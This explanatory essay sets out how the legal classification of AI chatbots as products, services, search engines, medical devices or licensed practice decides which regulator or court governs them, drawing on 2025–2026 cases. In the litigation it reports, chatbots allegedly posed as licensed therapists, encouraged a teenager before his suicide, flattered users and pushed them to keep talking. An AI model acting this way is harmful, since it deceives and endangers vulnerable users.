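# How the Legal Classification of AI Systems Decides Which Regulator Governs Them

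## Why a system's legal category decides its regulator

Most regulators have power only over the kinds of thing that a statute names, such as medical devices, securities or search engines. Many of those statutes are older than chatbots, so before an authority can inspect, license or fine an AI system, someone has to decide which kind of thing it is. This decision is the system's legal classification, and in 2026 regulators and litigants classified chatbots in conflicting ways. In August the European Commission, the EU's executive body, designated OpenAI's ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Plaintiffs in San Francisco are suing over the same service under product liability law, as Gibson (2026) reports in *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*. The Pennsylvania State Board of Medicine, in its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), accused the company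 behind Character.AI, a site where users talk with invented characters, of practising medicine without a licence. In a federal court in Illinois, the insurer Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) accused OpenAI of practising law without a licence.

These services are technically similar, since a language model takes in text and produces more text, but the legal powers that apply to them differ much more. The Commission can demand an assessment of ChatGPT's risks and fine OpenAI up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover, a figure from eMarketer's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*. A California court can award damages to a family. Pennsylvania's board seeks an order to stop but no money. Nippon Life wants $10.3 million, according to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026), which argues that the case belongs under product liability instead. None of the four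 relies on a law written for AI. The Illinois licensing statute dates from the mid-1800s, as Kalish (2026) notes in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*.

### Scope definitions

A statute's scope definition sets out what a regulator has power over. For example, before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency for medicines and medical devices, can block the sale of a product, it must show that the product is a drug, a device or something else on Congress's list. If it cannot, it has no power under the statute to block the sale, however dangerous the product may be.

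The FDA's attempt to regulate cigarettes depended on whether they fit a legal category. According to the US Department of Justice's petition to the Supreme Court, Congress widened the definition of a drug in 1938 to include articles other than food that are intended to affect the body's structure or functions. In 1996 the FDA reasoned that nicotine has such effects and that a cigarette is a device for delivering it. On that basis, it restricted the sale and advertising of tobacco, especially to minors. Tobacco companies sued, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled for them five to four in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation*.

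The majority accepted that tobacco was harmful and based its argument on that harm. The FDA may leave a device on the market only if it is safe, and the agency had itself found cigarettes unsafe, so if it had power over cigarettes, it would have had to ban them. *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson*, Tobacco Control Laws' summary of the case, explains that the Court thought Congress had never intended such a ban. Justice O'Connor wrote that an agency's power "must always be grounded in a valid grant of authority from Congress". The four dissenters thought that the plain words of the definition, together with the statute's purpose of protecting health, gave the FDA that authority. In 2009, Congress passed a statute that named tobacco and gave the FDA power over it.

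Even if a regulator is right that chatbots are dangerous, that does not give it the power to regulate them. The case also supports the view that a system may fit the literal words of a definition and still fall outside it, if including the system would make the rest of the statute incoherent.

The Commission works under a similar constraint. In October 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature, nearly three times the 45 million at which a search engine counts as very large. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) explained that it was still unclear whether a service that composes answers instead of listing links is a search engine at all. The Commission made the designation ten months after OpenAI's report. A regulator can also lose power it once had. In May 2025 the Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, an adult video site with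 fewer than 45 million users, and the heavier duties lapsed four months later.

A statute's definition of what it covers applies only to that statute, even when another statute uses the same term. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines, imposes duties on services classified as an "online search engine". Under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, the same label can be a benefit, because chatbots that meet that law's definition can qualify for access to Google's search data, as Search Engine Journal reported.

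### Regulation and liability

Regulation lets a public body act under a standing power without waiting for anyone to get hurt. In the Pennsylvania case, a state investigator opened a free account and chatted with a character. The board's petition names no injured patient and doesn't need to, because the state's Medical Practice Act allows a court to forbid unlicensed practice without proof of harm. Legislatures can act even earlier. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. The EU's AI Act goes furthest, requiring a conformity assessment (a check against the legal requirements) before a high-risk system reaches the market, as well as imposing duties after sale. US state laws require no approval before release, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for legal practitioners.

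Liability works through the courts, usually after someone has been harmed and sues. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs in the California cases say ChatGPT drove people to self-harm and in some cases suicide. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), in The San Francisco Focal, counts 33 plaintiffs. It is less clear whether anyone could sue before an AI disaster happens. The lawyers' answer in the headline of Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* was "Not So Fast". A plaintiff in a US federal court has to show an injury that has happened or is close at hand, which is hard to do for a catastrophe that might come in some later year.

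Regulation and liability overlap in when they take effect. Regulators also punish firms after the event. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, Temu €200 million in May 2026 and AliExpress €550 million in July 2026. Liability has some effect in advance, because a firm that expects to pay for defects has a reason to look for them. But unlike a regulator, a plaintiff cannot demand documents from a firm that nobody has yet sued.

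A system's legal category also matters in court, even though courts can hear claims for damages without the scope definition an agency needs. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer may owe damages for a defective product without proof of negligence, whereas a service provider usually pays only if it was negligent. Writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Petruta Pirvan points out that the EU has extended strict liability to software and AI systems but in early 2025 withdrew a separate proposal that would have made negligence easier to prove. Negligence claims in the EU therefore still fall under 27 different national laws.

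### Preemption

When state and federal law conflict, the US Constitution gives priority to federal law, which displaces the state rule. This is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by regulating a field so fully that it leaves the states no room, or by passing a law that a firm cannot obey together with the state's. How much state law is preempted depends on which federal statute applies, and that depends on the system's legal category.

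Federal law displaces much of state law on medical devices. Congress barred the states from setting safety requirements for a device that differ from the FDA's or add to them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court counted a damages suit as such a requirement, so a patient whose heart catheter had burst could not sue its maker over a design that the FDA had approved. Under *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), devices that reach the market through the FDA's less demanding clearance process get much less of this protection. A firm might therefore prefer the stricter regulator, because full FDA approval, though slow and expensive, blocks many lawsuits.

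AI as such had no comparable protection from state law when Chambers published its guide in May 2026. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI statute, and the guide describes a patchwork of state laws with inconsistent thresholds and enforcement. Whether federal law preempts state law for a given system therefore depends on which older legal category the system falls into.

EU law similarly takes priority over national law. The Digital Services Act also changes who supervises search engines and platforms. Member states oversee the smaller ones established on their territory, while the European Commission is the primary regulator of those with at least 45 million users.

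### Model, system and application

The word "ChatGPT" can refer to a model, a system or an application, and a regulator may have power over only one of them. The model is the set of numbers, called parameters, that a developer adjusts during training. The system is the software built around the model, including web search, memory, filters and monitoring. The application is the service people use, with a name, a price and a stated purpose. In its complaint, Nippon Life distinguishes OpenAI's GPT models from ChatGPT, which runs on them. In its petition, Pennsylvania describes Character.AI as an interface through which users reach the company's language model.

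Most categories attach to the application, because they depend on what a firm offers and to whom. Agence Europe quoted a Commission source who compared ChatGPT to a search engine and added that the conclusion would have been different if it were part of a social network, as the chatbot Grok is part of X. The Commission has taken that approach to Grok, opening an investigation in January 2026 under X's existing designation as a very large online platform.

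The separation is incomplete, though. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) refers to powers to examine the functions behind a designated service and, where applicable, "any related system". In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a liability claim proceed against Google as the maker of a component of Character.AI, on the theory that Google's models and computing had gone into the finished product. Rinkerman's *Is Your AI a "Guilty Party" in Civil and Criminal Cases?* (2026) sets out that reasoning. The parties settled in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google was liable.

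### The categories

The table gives the main categories in simplified form. The last column holds the strongest power that follows from each.

| Category | Question that decides it | Who gains power in the US | Who gains power in the EU | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Did someone supply a thing with a defect that caused harm? | Courts; the Consumer Product Safety Commission for consumer goods | National courts; national product safety authorities | Damages without proof of carelessness |
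| Service | Did the provider take reasonable care? | Courts | National courts | Damages on proof of carelessness |
| Speech | Is the output expression that the constitution protects? | Nobody; courts can strike down rules | Nobody; courts can strike down rules | None |
| Search engine or online platform | Does it search the web for users, or spread what users post? | No dedicated regulator | The Commission from 45 million users; mainly national authorities below that | None in the US; audit and fine in the EU |
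| Infrastructure or common carrier | Does it carry traffic for all comers, or do essential services depend on it? | Federal Communications Commission; state utility commissions | National telecoms and cybersecurity authorities | Licence in the US; audit and fine in the EU |
| Medical device | Does the maker intend it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease? | FDA | Notified bodies (independent assessors) and national authorities | Approval before sale |
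| Medical or legal practice | Does it do, or claim a licence to do, work reserved for licensed people? | State medical boards; state supreme courts and bar authorities | National professional bodies | Licence |
| Financial instrument | Do buyers put in money and expect profit from other people's efforts? | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | National financial authorities | Registration of the offer, or approval of its prospectus, before sale |
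| Financial advice | Does a firm recommend investments to clients as a business? | SEC; state securities regulators | National financial authorities | Licence or registration |
| Frontier model | Did the developer train it with more computation than a set limit? | State officials, such as California's attorney general | The Commission's AI Office | Fine; in the EU also withdrawal from the market |

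Speech differs from the other rows because a firm that wins a speech claim can take power away from the bodies in those rows. The other rows can overlap. The law firm Cooley (2026) observes that the conduct in the Pennsylvania case raises questions for the FDA and the licensing board, and under new state laws on AI in healthcare. Plaintiffs also combine categories. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California over her death. They allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence when it drew up a schedule for reducing her medication, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

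### The sample assistant

A hypothetical chatbot, the sample assistant, illustrates how each of these tests applies. Its web search has 50 million average monthly users in the EU, a little over the Commission's threshold. It answers questions about health, law and investments from anyone who asks. Its developer also sells hospitals and banks access to the model, which they build into their own software. The developer trained that model with 3×10^26 operations, three times the threshold in California's frontier-model law and thirty times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The developer earns $2 billion a year, above the $500 million at which California's heavier duties begin.

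Anyone with the figures can check them against a threshold, but it is harder to decide whether answers about health make the assistant a medical device. That depends largely on its intended use, meaning the purpose its maker gives it through claims, labels and design, and a general chatbot's maker will usually disclaim any medical purpose. A hospital that puts the same model into a tool for sorting emergency patients has made a different application with a stated medical purpose, and the FDA could have power over that tool but not over the public chatbot. After launch, the developer can still change some of the facts that decide the assistant's legal category. If it switched off web search in Europe, the case for calling the assistant a search engine would mostly disappear, but the frontier-model rules would still apply because they depend on training that has already happened.

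## How to classify a system, and who has the last word

No statute sets out a procedure for classifying an AI system, but courts and agencies have dealt with enough other disputed products to suggest an order of work:

1. Fix the object. It may be the model's weights (another name for its parameters), hosted access to the model, an application, one feature, a single output, or the firm.
2. List the statutes whose scope definitions might reach that object.
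3. Apply the test in each definition.
4. Check for exclusions and for preemption.
5. Ask who decides, and on what evidence.
6. Record every category that fits, since categories rarely exclude one another.

The steps overlap in practice. A lawyer may not know which object matters until she has read a statute in step 2, and then she has to go back to step 1.

### Fixing the object

The sample assistant involves all six objects. Its developer could publish the weights for anyone to download, or keep them and sell hospitals hosted access, with each query going to the developer's own servers. The public chatbot is an application, web search is one of its features, an answer about a drug dose is an output, and the developer is a firm. California's frontier-model law applies to the firm because of what it trained, whereas the EU's search-engine rules depend on the search feature. The choice of object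 can also change the user count. OpenAI counted the users of ChatGPT's search feature for the Commission, and that group may not include everyone who uses ChatGPT.

The boundary between a model and a system causes particular trouble because the EU's AI Act gives different duties to the providers of each. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and 37 academic records, chosen from 896. They found 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term but only 43 of a model, many of which describe a model only by its relation to a system. They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture (the structure that connects them), and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. On this definition, a hospital changes the model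 if it retrains its copy, but changes only the system if it adds a filter to block some answers.

Three disputes that Sun and colleagues discuss show what depends on the boundary. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the underlying model because it found that the components around the model had elicited the obscene output. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data OpenAI had used to train the model. OpenAI got the service restored by adding disclosures to the application, although the data may still be embedded in the model. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition software, argued that its algorithm was a neutral component, separate from its database of faces. It kept operating in most of the US but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues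 attribute this difference mainly to privacy law, so the case is weak evidence that the argument works.

### Kinds of test

Scope definitions use a small number of tests, and a firm can escape some of them much more cheaply than others.

| Test | Question | Example | What a firm must change to alter the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | What sort of thing is it? | "Device" as a physical article | The product, or the way the firm supplies it |
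| Function | What does it do, or what could it easily do? | "Firearm" | The product |
| Intended use | What purpose does its maker give it? | Medical device | The wording, and possibly the product |
| Holding out | Does someone claim to be a licensed professional? | Practice of medicine | The wording, including what a chatbot writes |
| Size | How many users, how much revenue, how much computation? | Very large search engine; frontier model | The scale of the business; for computation, the next model |

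In 2025, after laboratories sued, a federal judge in Texas struck down an FDA rule that treated laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and runs itself, as medical devices. The FDA had adopted the rule the year before and estimated that it would initially affect about 79,000 tests. As Papagiannopoulos explains in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, the judge reasoned that the words in the statute's definition of a device, such as "instrument", "apparatus" and "machine", all refer to physical objects, and held that a laboratory test is a professional service. Likewise, a radiologist's reading of an X-ray is not a device, even though it relies on one.

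Papagiannopoulos suggests that firms could use this reasoning in disputes over clinical AI. The reasoning probably would not put all software beyond the FDA's reach. Congress has excluded certain software from the definition of a device, which would have been pointless if no software could be a device. The ruling also comes from a single trial court, and the government did not appeal. To rely on the ruling, a firm might have its own clinicians run the model and sell their findings, but that is a different business from selling software.

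Five days earlier, another agency had won a case about function. The Gun Control Act of 1968 covers any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire a projectile. Some companies sold kits of gun parts for assembly at home without running background checks, claiming that the kits were not firearms and that they needed no licence. The federal firearms bureau, ATF, issued a rule covering kits that buyers could readily complete. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), seven of the nine Supreme Court justices rejected the argument that the Act could never cover such a kit.

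The Supreme Court majority worked from one example, a kit called "Buy Build Shoot". Someone who had never seen the kit before used common tools to make a pistol from it in 21 minutes. The Act expressly counts a starter gun as a weapon, and converting one to live fire can take nearly an hour, so the majority concluded that the kit had to count too. It added that people often call unfinished objects by the name of the finished product, such as when they call a flat-packed table a table. It left open how incomplete a kit must be before it falls outside the Act.

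An old definition can therefore cover a product that nobody had in mind when Congress wrote it. A regulator might similarly argue that an existing definition covers a general model that needs only a short prompt to start sorting emergency patients. The comparison is imperfect because the gun statute, unlike most statutes, mentions ready conversion.

Holding out looks like the easiest test to escape by rewording when the claims are in a company's own advertising, which it can edit in an afternoon. It is harder to escape when a chatbot's character claims to be a doctor, because the model generates the words and the developer may have to retrain it or filter its output to stop the claim. A firm can't escape a size test by rewording, except where it has some choice about what to count.

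### Exclusions and overlaps

Some exclusions are in the definition. The part of the drug definition that covers effects on the body, for example, leaves out food. Other exclusions come from another statute. In the laboratory case, Congress had passed separate laws on the quality of laboratory testing, which a different federal agency administers. The FDA argued that these laws complemented its own regulation, because they dealt with how well laboratories perform tests, while its regulation dealt with how well the tests are designed. The judge disagreed because he thought the 1988 laboratory statute would have made little sense if the FDA had already had power over the same tests.

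So courts don't always uphold overlapping authority, and when they reject it, part of the problem may have no regulator. Papagiannopoulos notes that for most laboratory-developed tests no federal rule now covers clinical validity, meaning how accurately a test identifies or predicts a condition. This is also the stage to consider preemption, because it depends on the federal category.

### Who decides

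The firm usually classifies its own system first, when it decides whether to register a product, apply for approval or report its user numbers. If an agency disagrees, it needs evidence suited to the legal test. Advertisements and labels can show a product's intended use, a trial assembly can show how easily a gun kit becomes a working gun, and an investigator's conversation with a chatbot can show what the chatbot holds itself out to be. If the firm contests the agency's decision, a court reviews it. In the EU, the General Court can review the Commission's designations.

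Legislatures can overrule both regulators and courts. In the 1970s a public health association asked the Consumer Product Safety Commission to regulate high-tar cigarettes as hazardous substances. The commission replied that it had no such power, but a district court held that it did. In 1976, before the commission could act, Congress removed tobacco from the hazardous substances law.

### Why tobacco fell outside the definition

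*Brown & Williamson*, the 2000 tobacco case, is the best-known example of a product that seemed to fit a definition but still fell outside it. The manufacturers made no medical claims for cigarettes, so the FDA had to show another way that they "intended" an effect on the body. It argued that nicotine's effects were so well known that it could treat manufacturers as intending them. It also found that people used tobacco almost entirely for those effects, and that companies' research and conduct showed they had designed cigarettes to deliver active doses of nicotine. The companies answered that only a seller's express claims count. The US Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that the FDA was right about intent, but still ruled against the agency.

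Part of the reason was that FDA power over cigarettes would have led to a ban. The majority inferred from the agency's findings about the dangers of tobacco that no directions for use could make cigarettes safe, so the statute would have barred their sale. The FDA had tried to avoid this result by weighing the dangers of cigarettes against the consequences of a ban, such as mass withdrawal symptoms and a black market. The majority replied that the statutory test is instead whether a product is safe for the person using it.

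The majority also relied on events since 1938. Congress had passed six statutes on tobacco and health since 1965. Throughout that time the FDA had told Congress that it had no authority over cigarettes sold without health claims, a position its predecessor had first taken in 1914. The Court concluded that Congress had built its own scheme on that understanding and had in effect ratified the FDA's position. Finally, the majority did not believe that Congress would give an agency a decision of such "economic and political significance" in "so cryptic a fashion".

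It is uncertain how much of this reasoning applies to chatbots. The argument from later statutes is much weaker for AI, because Congress has passed no comparable series of AI laws. The ban argument would matter if the FDA claimed power over a general chatbot and then could not find reasonable assurance that it was safe. The point about significance applies most easily. Courts have since developed it into the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress for a decision of great economic or political importance. Agencies also have a reason to be careful about what they disclaim, because if a regulator tells Congress for years that chatbots are outside its power, a firm can later use those statements against it, as the tobacco companies did.

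### From *Chevron* to *Loper Bright*

The FDA lost the tobacco case under a rule that favoured agencies. The Supreme Court set out that rule in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a case about whether states could treat all the polluting equipment at a plant as one "stationary source" under the Clean Air Act. Under its two-step test, a court first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the question. If it had, as the majority in the tobacco case thought, the court applied Congress's answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even one the court would not have chosen itself. This is known as deference, and an agency could get it even after changing its mind.

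The Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), with three justices dissenting. The majority relied on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires the reviewing court to decide "all relevant questions of law". Judges must now find the best reading of a statute themselves and reject any other reading by an agency, even a reasonable one.

The government had defended *Chevron* by arguing that agencies know their subjects, that deference keeps federal law uniform, and that filling gaps in a statute is partly a policy choice, which officials should make. The Supreme Court majority answered that an ambiguity is often an accident and doesn't show that Congress wanted the agency to resolve it. Courts can still learn from an agency's expertise without being bound by its conclusion. The majority thought deference least appropriate where the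 ambiguity concerns the scope of the agency's own power, as it does in a dispute over classification.

If the FDA decided to treat the sample assistant as a medical device because millions of people ask it about their symptoms, it would have to persuade a court that the best reading of "intended" covers a use the developer disclaims but knows about. Before 2024, the agency could have argued instead that "intended" is ambiguous and that its reading was permissible.

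Courts still review an agency's findings of fact deferentially, so a careful record of what users ask, what the assistant answers and what the developer knew would be hard to challenge. The agency would have more difficulty defending its reading of the statute, because courts give most weight to readings that an agency adopted around the time the statute was passed and has held ever since. No agency can have such a long-held reading about chatbots, though it may have one about a word such as "intended". The FDA long maintained that it had no power over cigarettes sold without health claims, and that reading of "intended" would help the developer.

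The agency's best hope might be a statute that gives it discretion to define a term or fill in details. Walker and Corcoran (2026), in *A Bright Spot for Lawyers Seeking to Build on Loper Bright*, point to an exception in the ruling for such delegations, under which a court checks only that the agency has stayed within the limits of the delegation and reasoned properly. One labour statute, for example, exempts certain companions for elderly and infirm people "as such terms are defined" by the Secretary of Labor. An agency that wants to bring AI under an old law should look for words like these first. A general power to make rules is weaker support. ATF had one in the gun-kit case, and the justices still worked out the meaning of "weapon" for themselves.

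Even then the firm could invoke the major questions doctrine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that any scheme for approving AI would certainly raise the doctrine, and that no agency has specific and exclusive authority over AI capabilities. That seems right for a general licence to train or release models, but less obviously so for a rule about software that sorts hospital patients, because that is close to the agency's usual work.

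*Loper Bright*'s effect on results is hard to measure. Papagiannopoulos thinks the FDA might have won the laboratory case under *Chevron*. That is possible, but the judge found the text plain, and a judge who did so under *Chevron* would have stopped at its first step. The gun-kit case shows that an agency can still win by having the better reading.

*Loper Bright* can also lead to more regulation. ASAE's *For Associations, the New Era of Administrative Law Brings Opportunities and Risks* (2026) describes a Maryland case in which a federal court relied on it to rule against a Trump administration regulation on health insurance, because the statute probably required more protection than the regulation gave. A court could likewise rule against an agency that declared chatbots outside its statute.

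Court rulings on categories should also last longer than they did under *Chevron*, which let an agency move a service between categories when the administration changed, as the Federal Communications Commission did with broadband. Now, once a court has decided the best reading of a statute, the next administration cannot replace it with another permissible one. Earlier decisions that upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron* also remain good law. Presidents, however, have gained influence over which cases agencies bring. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from removal. The change matters more for bodies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission than for the FDA, whose head never had that protection.

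*Loper Bright* interprets a federal statute about federal agencies. It doesn't govern how much weight a Pennsylvania court gives the state's medical board, and it has no force in the EU. Congress could also give agencies more discretion. According to WatersTechnology's *Chevron’s absence leaves questions for elusive AI regulation in US*, Justice Kagan asked at oral argument in the companion case about a future AI law with "all kinds of delegations" to agencies. Courts would still have to respect any clear delegations in such a law.

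### Common errors

One common mistake is to classify "AI" as a whole. In *Is Artificial Intelligence a product or a service?*, written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, Prifti rightly warns against treating all AI systems alike, but then concludes that they resemble services more than products because making them takes individual skill. That conclusion groups a homework chatbot with a hospital's triage tool. The mistake shows up in sentences that use "AI" where the statute needs a particular article, service or person. Replacing "AI" with "the weights", and then with "the answer about a drug dose", usually shows whether the writer has identified what they are classifying.

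Another mistake is to treat a disclaimer as decisive. "Not medical advice" is evidence of intended use, and it could be very strong evidence if courts accept the tobacco companies' view that only express claims establish intended use. But it carries little weight when the legal test is function or size. The sellers of gun kits said that their products were not firearms, but the Supreme Court looked at what the kits contained. An analysis that quotes the terms of service but doesn't discuss the system's design, actual use or output has probably made this mistake.

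People also stop at the first category that fits. One sign of this is an answer that names one statute without listing the others its author checked. Someone who stopped at "search engine" for the sample assistant would be right about one EU law but would miss the frontier-model rules in the EU and California. Stopping early can also hide a reason the first category doesn't apply. In the laboratory case, the judge drew part of his argument against the FDA from a statute that another agency administers.

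## Product or service

Someone who sues over harm from a chatbot usually wants the court to call it a product, because strict liability rarely extends to services. The plaintiff must still prove that a defect caused the harm.

SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* traces the legal difference between products and services to Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court, who argued for strict liability in a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle and made it state law in 1963. Until then, an injured buyer generally needed either a contract with the manufacturer, which few shoppers had, or proof of carelessness somewhere on the production line. Traynor reasoned that the manufacturer should pay regardless, because it can foresee hazards that the public can't and can insure against them. Courts didn't extend strict liability to services because a customer deals directly with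 the provider, which makes carelessness easier to prove.

The bottle case was about a flaw in one item, while the chatbot suits mostly allege that the whole design is dangerous or that the firm failed to warn of a danger. California has two tests for a dangerous design. A design fails the first if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and the second if the design's risks outweigh its benefits, given the alternatives. The second test is close to a test of whether the designer took reasonable care. The law firm Epstein Becker Green points out that, even in a product case, a court may consider whether the maker acted reasonably. Product classification therefore probably helps people harmed by chatbots less than it helped people harmed by exploding bottles.

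The label also affects what regulators can do. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek the recall of a dangerous consumer product, but its statute defines a consumer product as an "article", which, like "device" in the laboratory case, suggests a physical thing.

### Software before chatbots

Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every US state except Louisiana has adopted, covers sales of goods, meaning movable things. Unless the seller disclaims it, a buyer of goods from a merchant gets an implied warranty that they are fit for their ordinary purpose. The Code provides no such warranty for services. Courts have disagreed about whether software counts as goods. In 1986, an Indiana court treated a custom-made program as a service because the customer was paying for the programmer's skill. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), a federal appeals court treated software as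 goods, reasoning that a lecture is not a good but a recording of it is. For mixed contracts, most courts ask whether the goods or the services predominate. Hosted access to a model looks more like a service on that test, since the customer never receives a copy.

These warranty cases are mostly disputes between businesses over lost money. For injuries, the closest precedents are about books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after using a mushroom encyclopaedia to decide which wild mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability because their complaint was about the book's ideas, not its paper or binding. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the court distinguished these from the book, comparing them to a compass. It added that software might be a product if it fails to do what its makers designed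 it to do. People use chatbots both for reference, like the encyclopaedia, and as instruments, like the charts.

Courts later took the same view of video games that had allegedly inspired violence, reasoning that the disc could be a product but not the story on it. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, courts were traditionally hesitant to treat software as a product. They then split over apps, as these rulings show.

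| Software | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook (California court, 2023) | Closer to a service | It connects its users; the court did not consider individual features |
| Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube (California court, 2023) | Not products | Nobody can touch them, and everyone uses them differently |
| The same platforms (federal court, 2023) | Some features can be products | In distribution and use, those features resemble physical goods |
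| Snapchat, in a suit over fentanyl deaths (California court) | Left open | Product or service is a "false dichotomy" for such an app |
| Lyft's app (Florida court, 2022) | Product | The plaintiff blamed the app's design for distracting a driver, not the information in it |

Some of this disagreement comes from procedure. In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), a California judge's tentative ruling let a product claim against Uber continue because the plaintiffs had alleged that the app was a product, which they did not yet have to prove. The judge also noted that written rulings by trial courts set no precedent, so other judges can rule differently.

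### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The first prominent ruling on a chatbot came from a federal court in Orlando. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had worked at Google on a language model called LaMDA. Google declined to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. The two left and founded Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. Google later supplied the company with computing resources, and in August 2024 it agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license Character's model and rehired both founders.

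Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14 and the app was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, but also to many others, including one that called itself a licensed therapist. According to his mother's complaint, he became addicted within a couple of months, withdrew from his family and gave up basketball. A human therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but did not know about the app. His parents took away his phone in February 2024. Five days later he found it and wrote to the character he felt he had fallen in love with. He told it he could come home to it right away, and it encouraged him. He died by suicide moments later.

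His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in October 2024. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that Character.AI is a service and that the First Amendment protects its output. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida rejected most of their arguments in her order of 21 May 2025, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). Conway had to assume that the facts in the complaint were true, so she decided only whether Garcia could win by proving them.

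Florida's strict liability rule gives examples of products, such as a car and a water heater, but doesn't define the term. Conway therefore looked at how other courts had treated apps and games, and divided the complaint's allegations in two. Some were about content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. The rest were about design, such as the app's failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of any way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and the characters' human mannerisms. She held that Character.AI is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app, but not so far as they arise from ideas or expressions within it.

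The division between design and content is easy to apply to an age check, which a firm can add without changing any character's text. It is much harder to apply to human mannerisms, because the complaint's examples, including stuttering and sounds such as "Uhm", reach the user as text. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. That reasoning may apply too broadly, because a plaintiff can describe almost any harmful answer as the result of a missing filter. A jury would have had to decide how far the design, rather than the content, caused the death.

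Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the finished product and this made the product defective. Conway said that it would not be enough for Character Technologies to have used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property, AI technology, and computing that the product could not have existed without, and this was enough for the claim to continue. A claim that Google had knowingly assisted Character Technologies' wrongdoing also continued, based partly on warnings from Google's own researchers about its models.

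Conway also wrote that she was not prepared "at this stage" to hold that the output was speech, so she did not dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. Garcia's negligence claims also survived, so if Conway had called Character.AI a service, the suit would have been narrower, but Garcia could still have pursued it.

In July 2025 Conway refused to let the defendants appeal before trial (George Mason University, 2026). In January 2026 Garcia settled with Character Technologies and Google, so neither a jury nor an appeals court tested the ruling, which remains one trial judge's view of Florida law, based on unproven allegations. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) treat the ruling as part of a wider change of mindset, from service to product. Goldman was more cautious in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He thought that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false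 hope, but also that such suits might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry".

### The San Francisco cases and the *K.G.M.* verdict

The largest group of chatbot injury suits is in California's state courts. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request, which OpenAI supported, to coordinate twelve suits against the company so that one judge can handle the issues they share. The proceeding in San Francisco County Superior Court is titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also known as JCCP 5431, but the title does not determine whether ChatGPT is legally a product. The lawyers who asked for coordination had called it "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation".

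Five of the first eight cases are about deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases in S.F. Superior Court*. The plaintiffs blame several features for users' dependence on ChatGPT:

- a memory that stores intimate details
- humanlike mannerisms
- sycophancy, meaning a tendency to agree with and flatter the user
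- constant prompting to continue the conversation
- availability at any hour

ChatGPT's memory feature is software built around the model, so a court that followed *Garcia* could easily treat it as part of the app. Sycophancy comes largely from training, and users see it only in what the chatbot writes.

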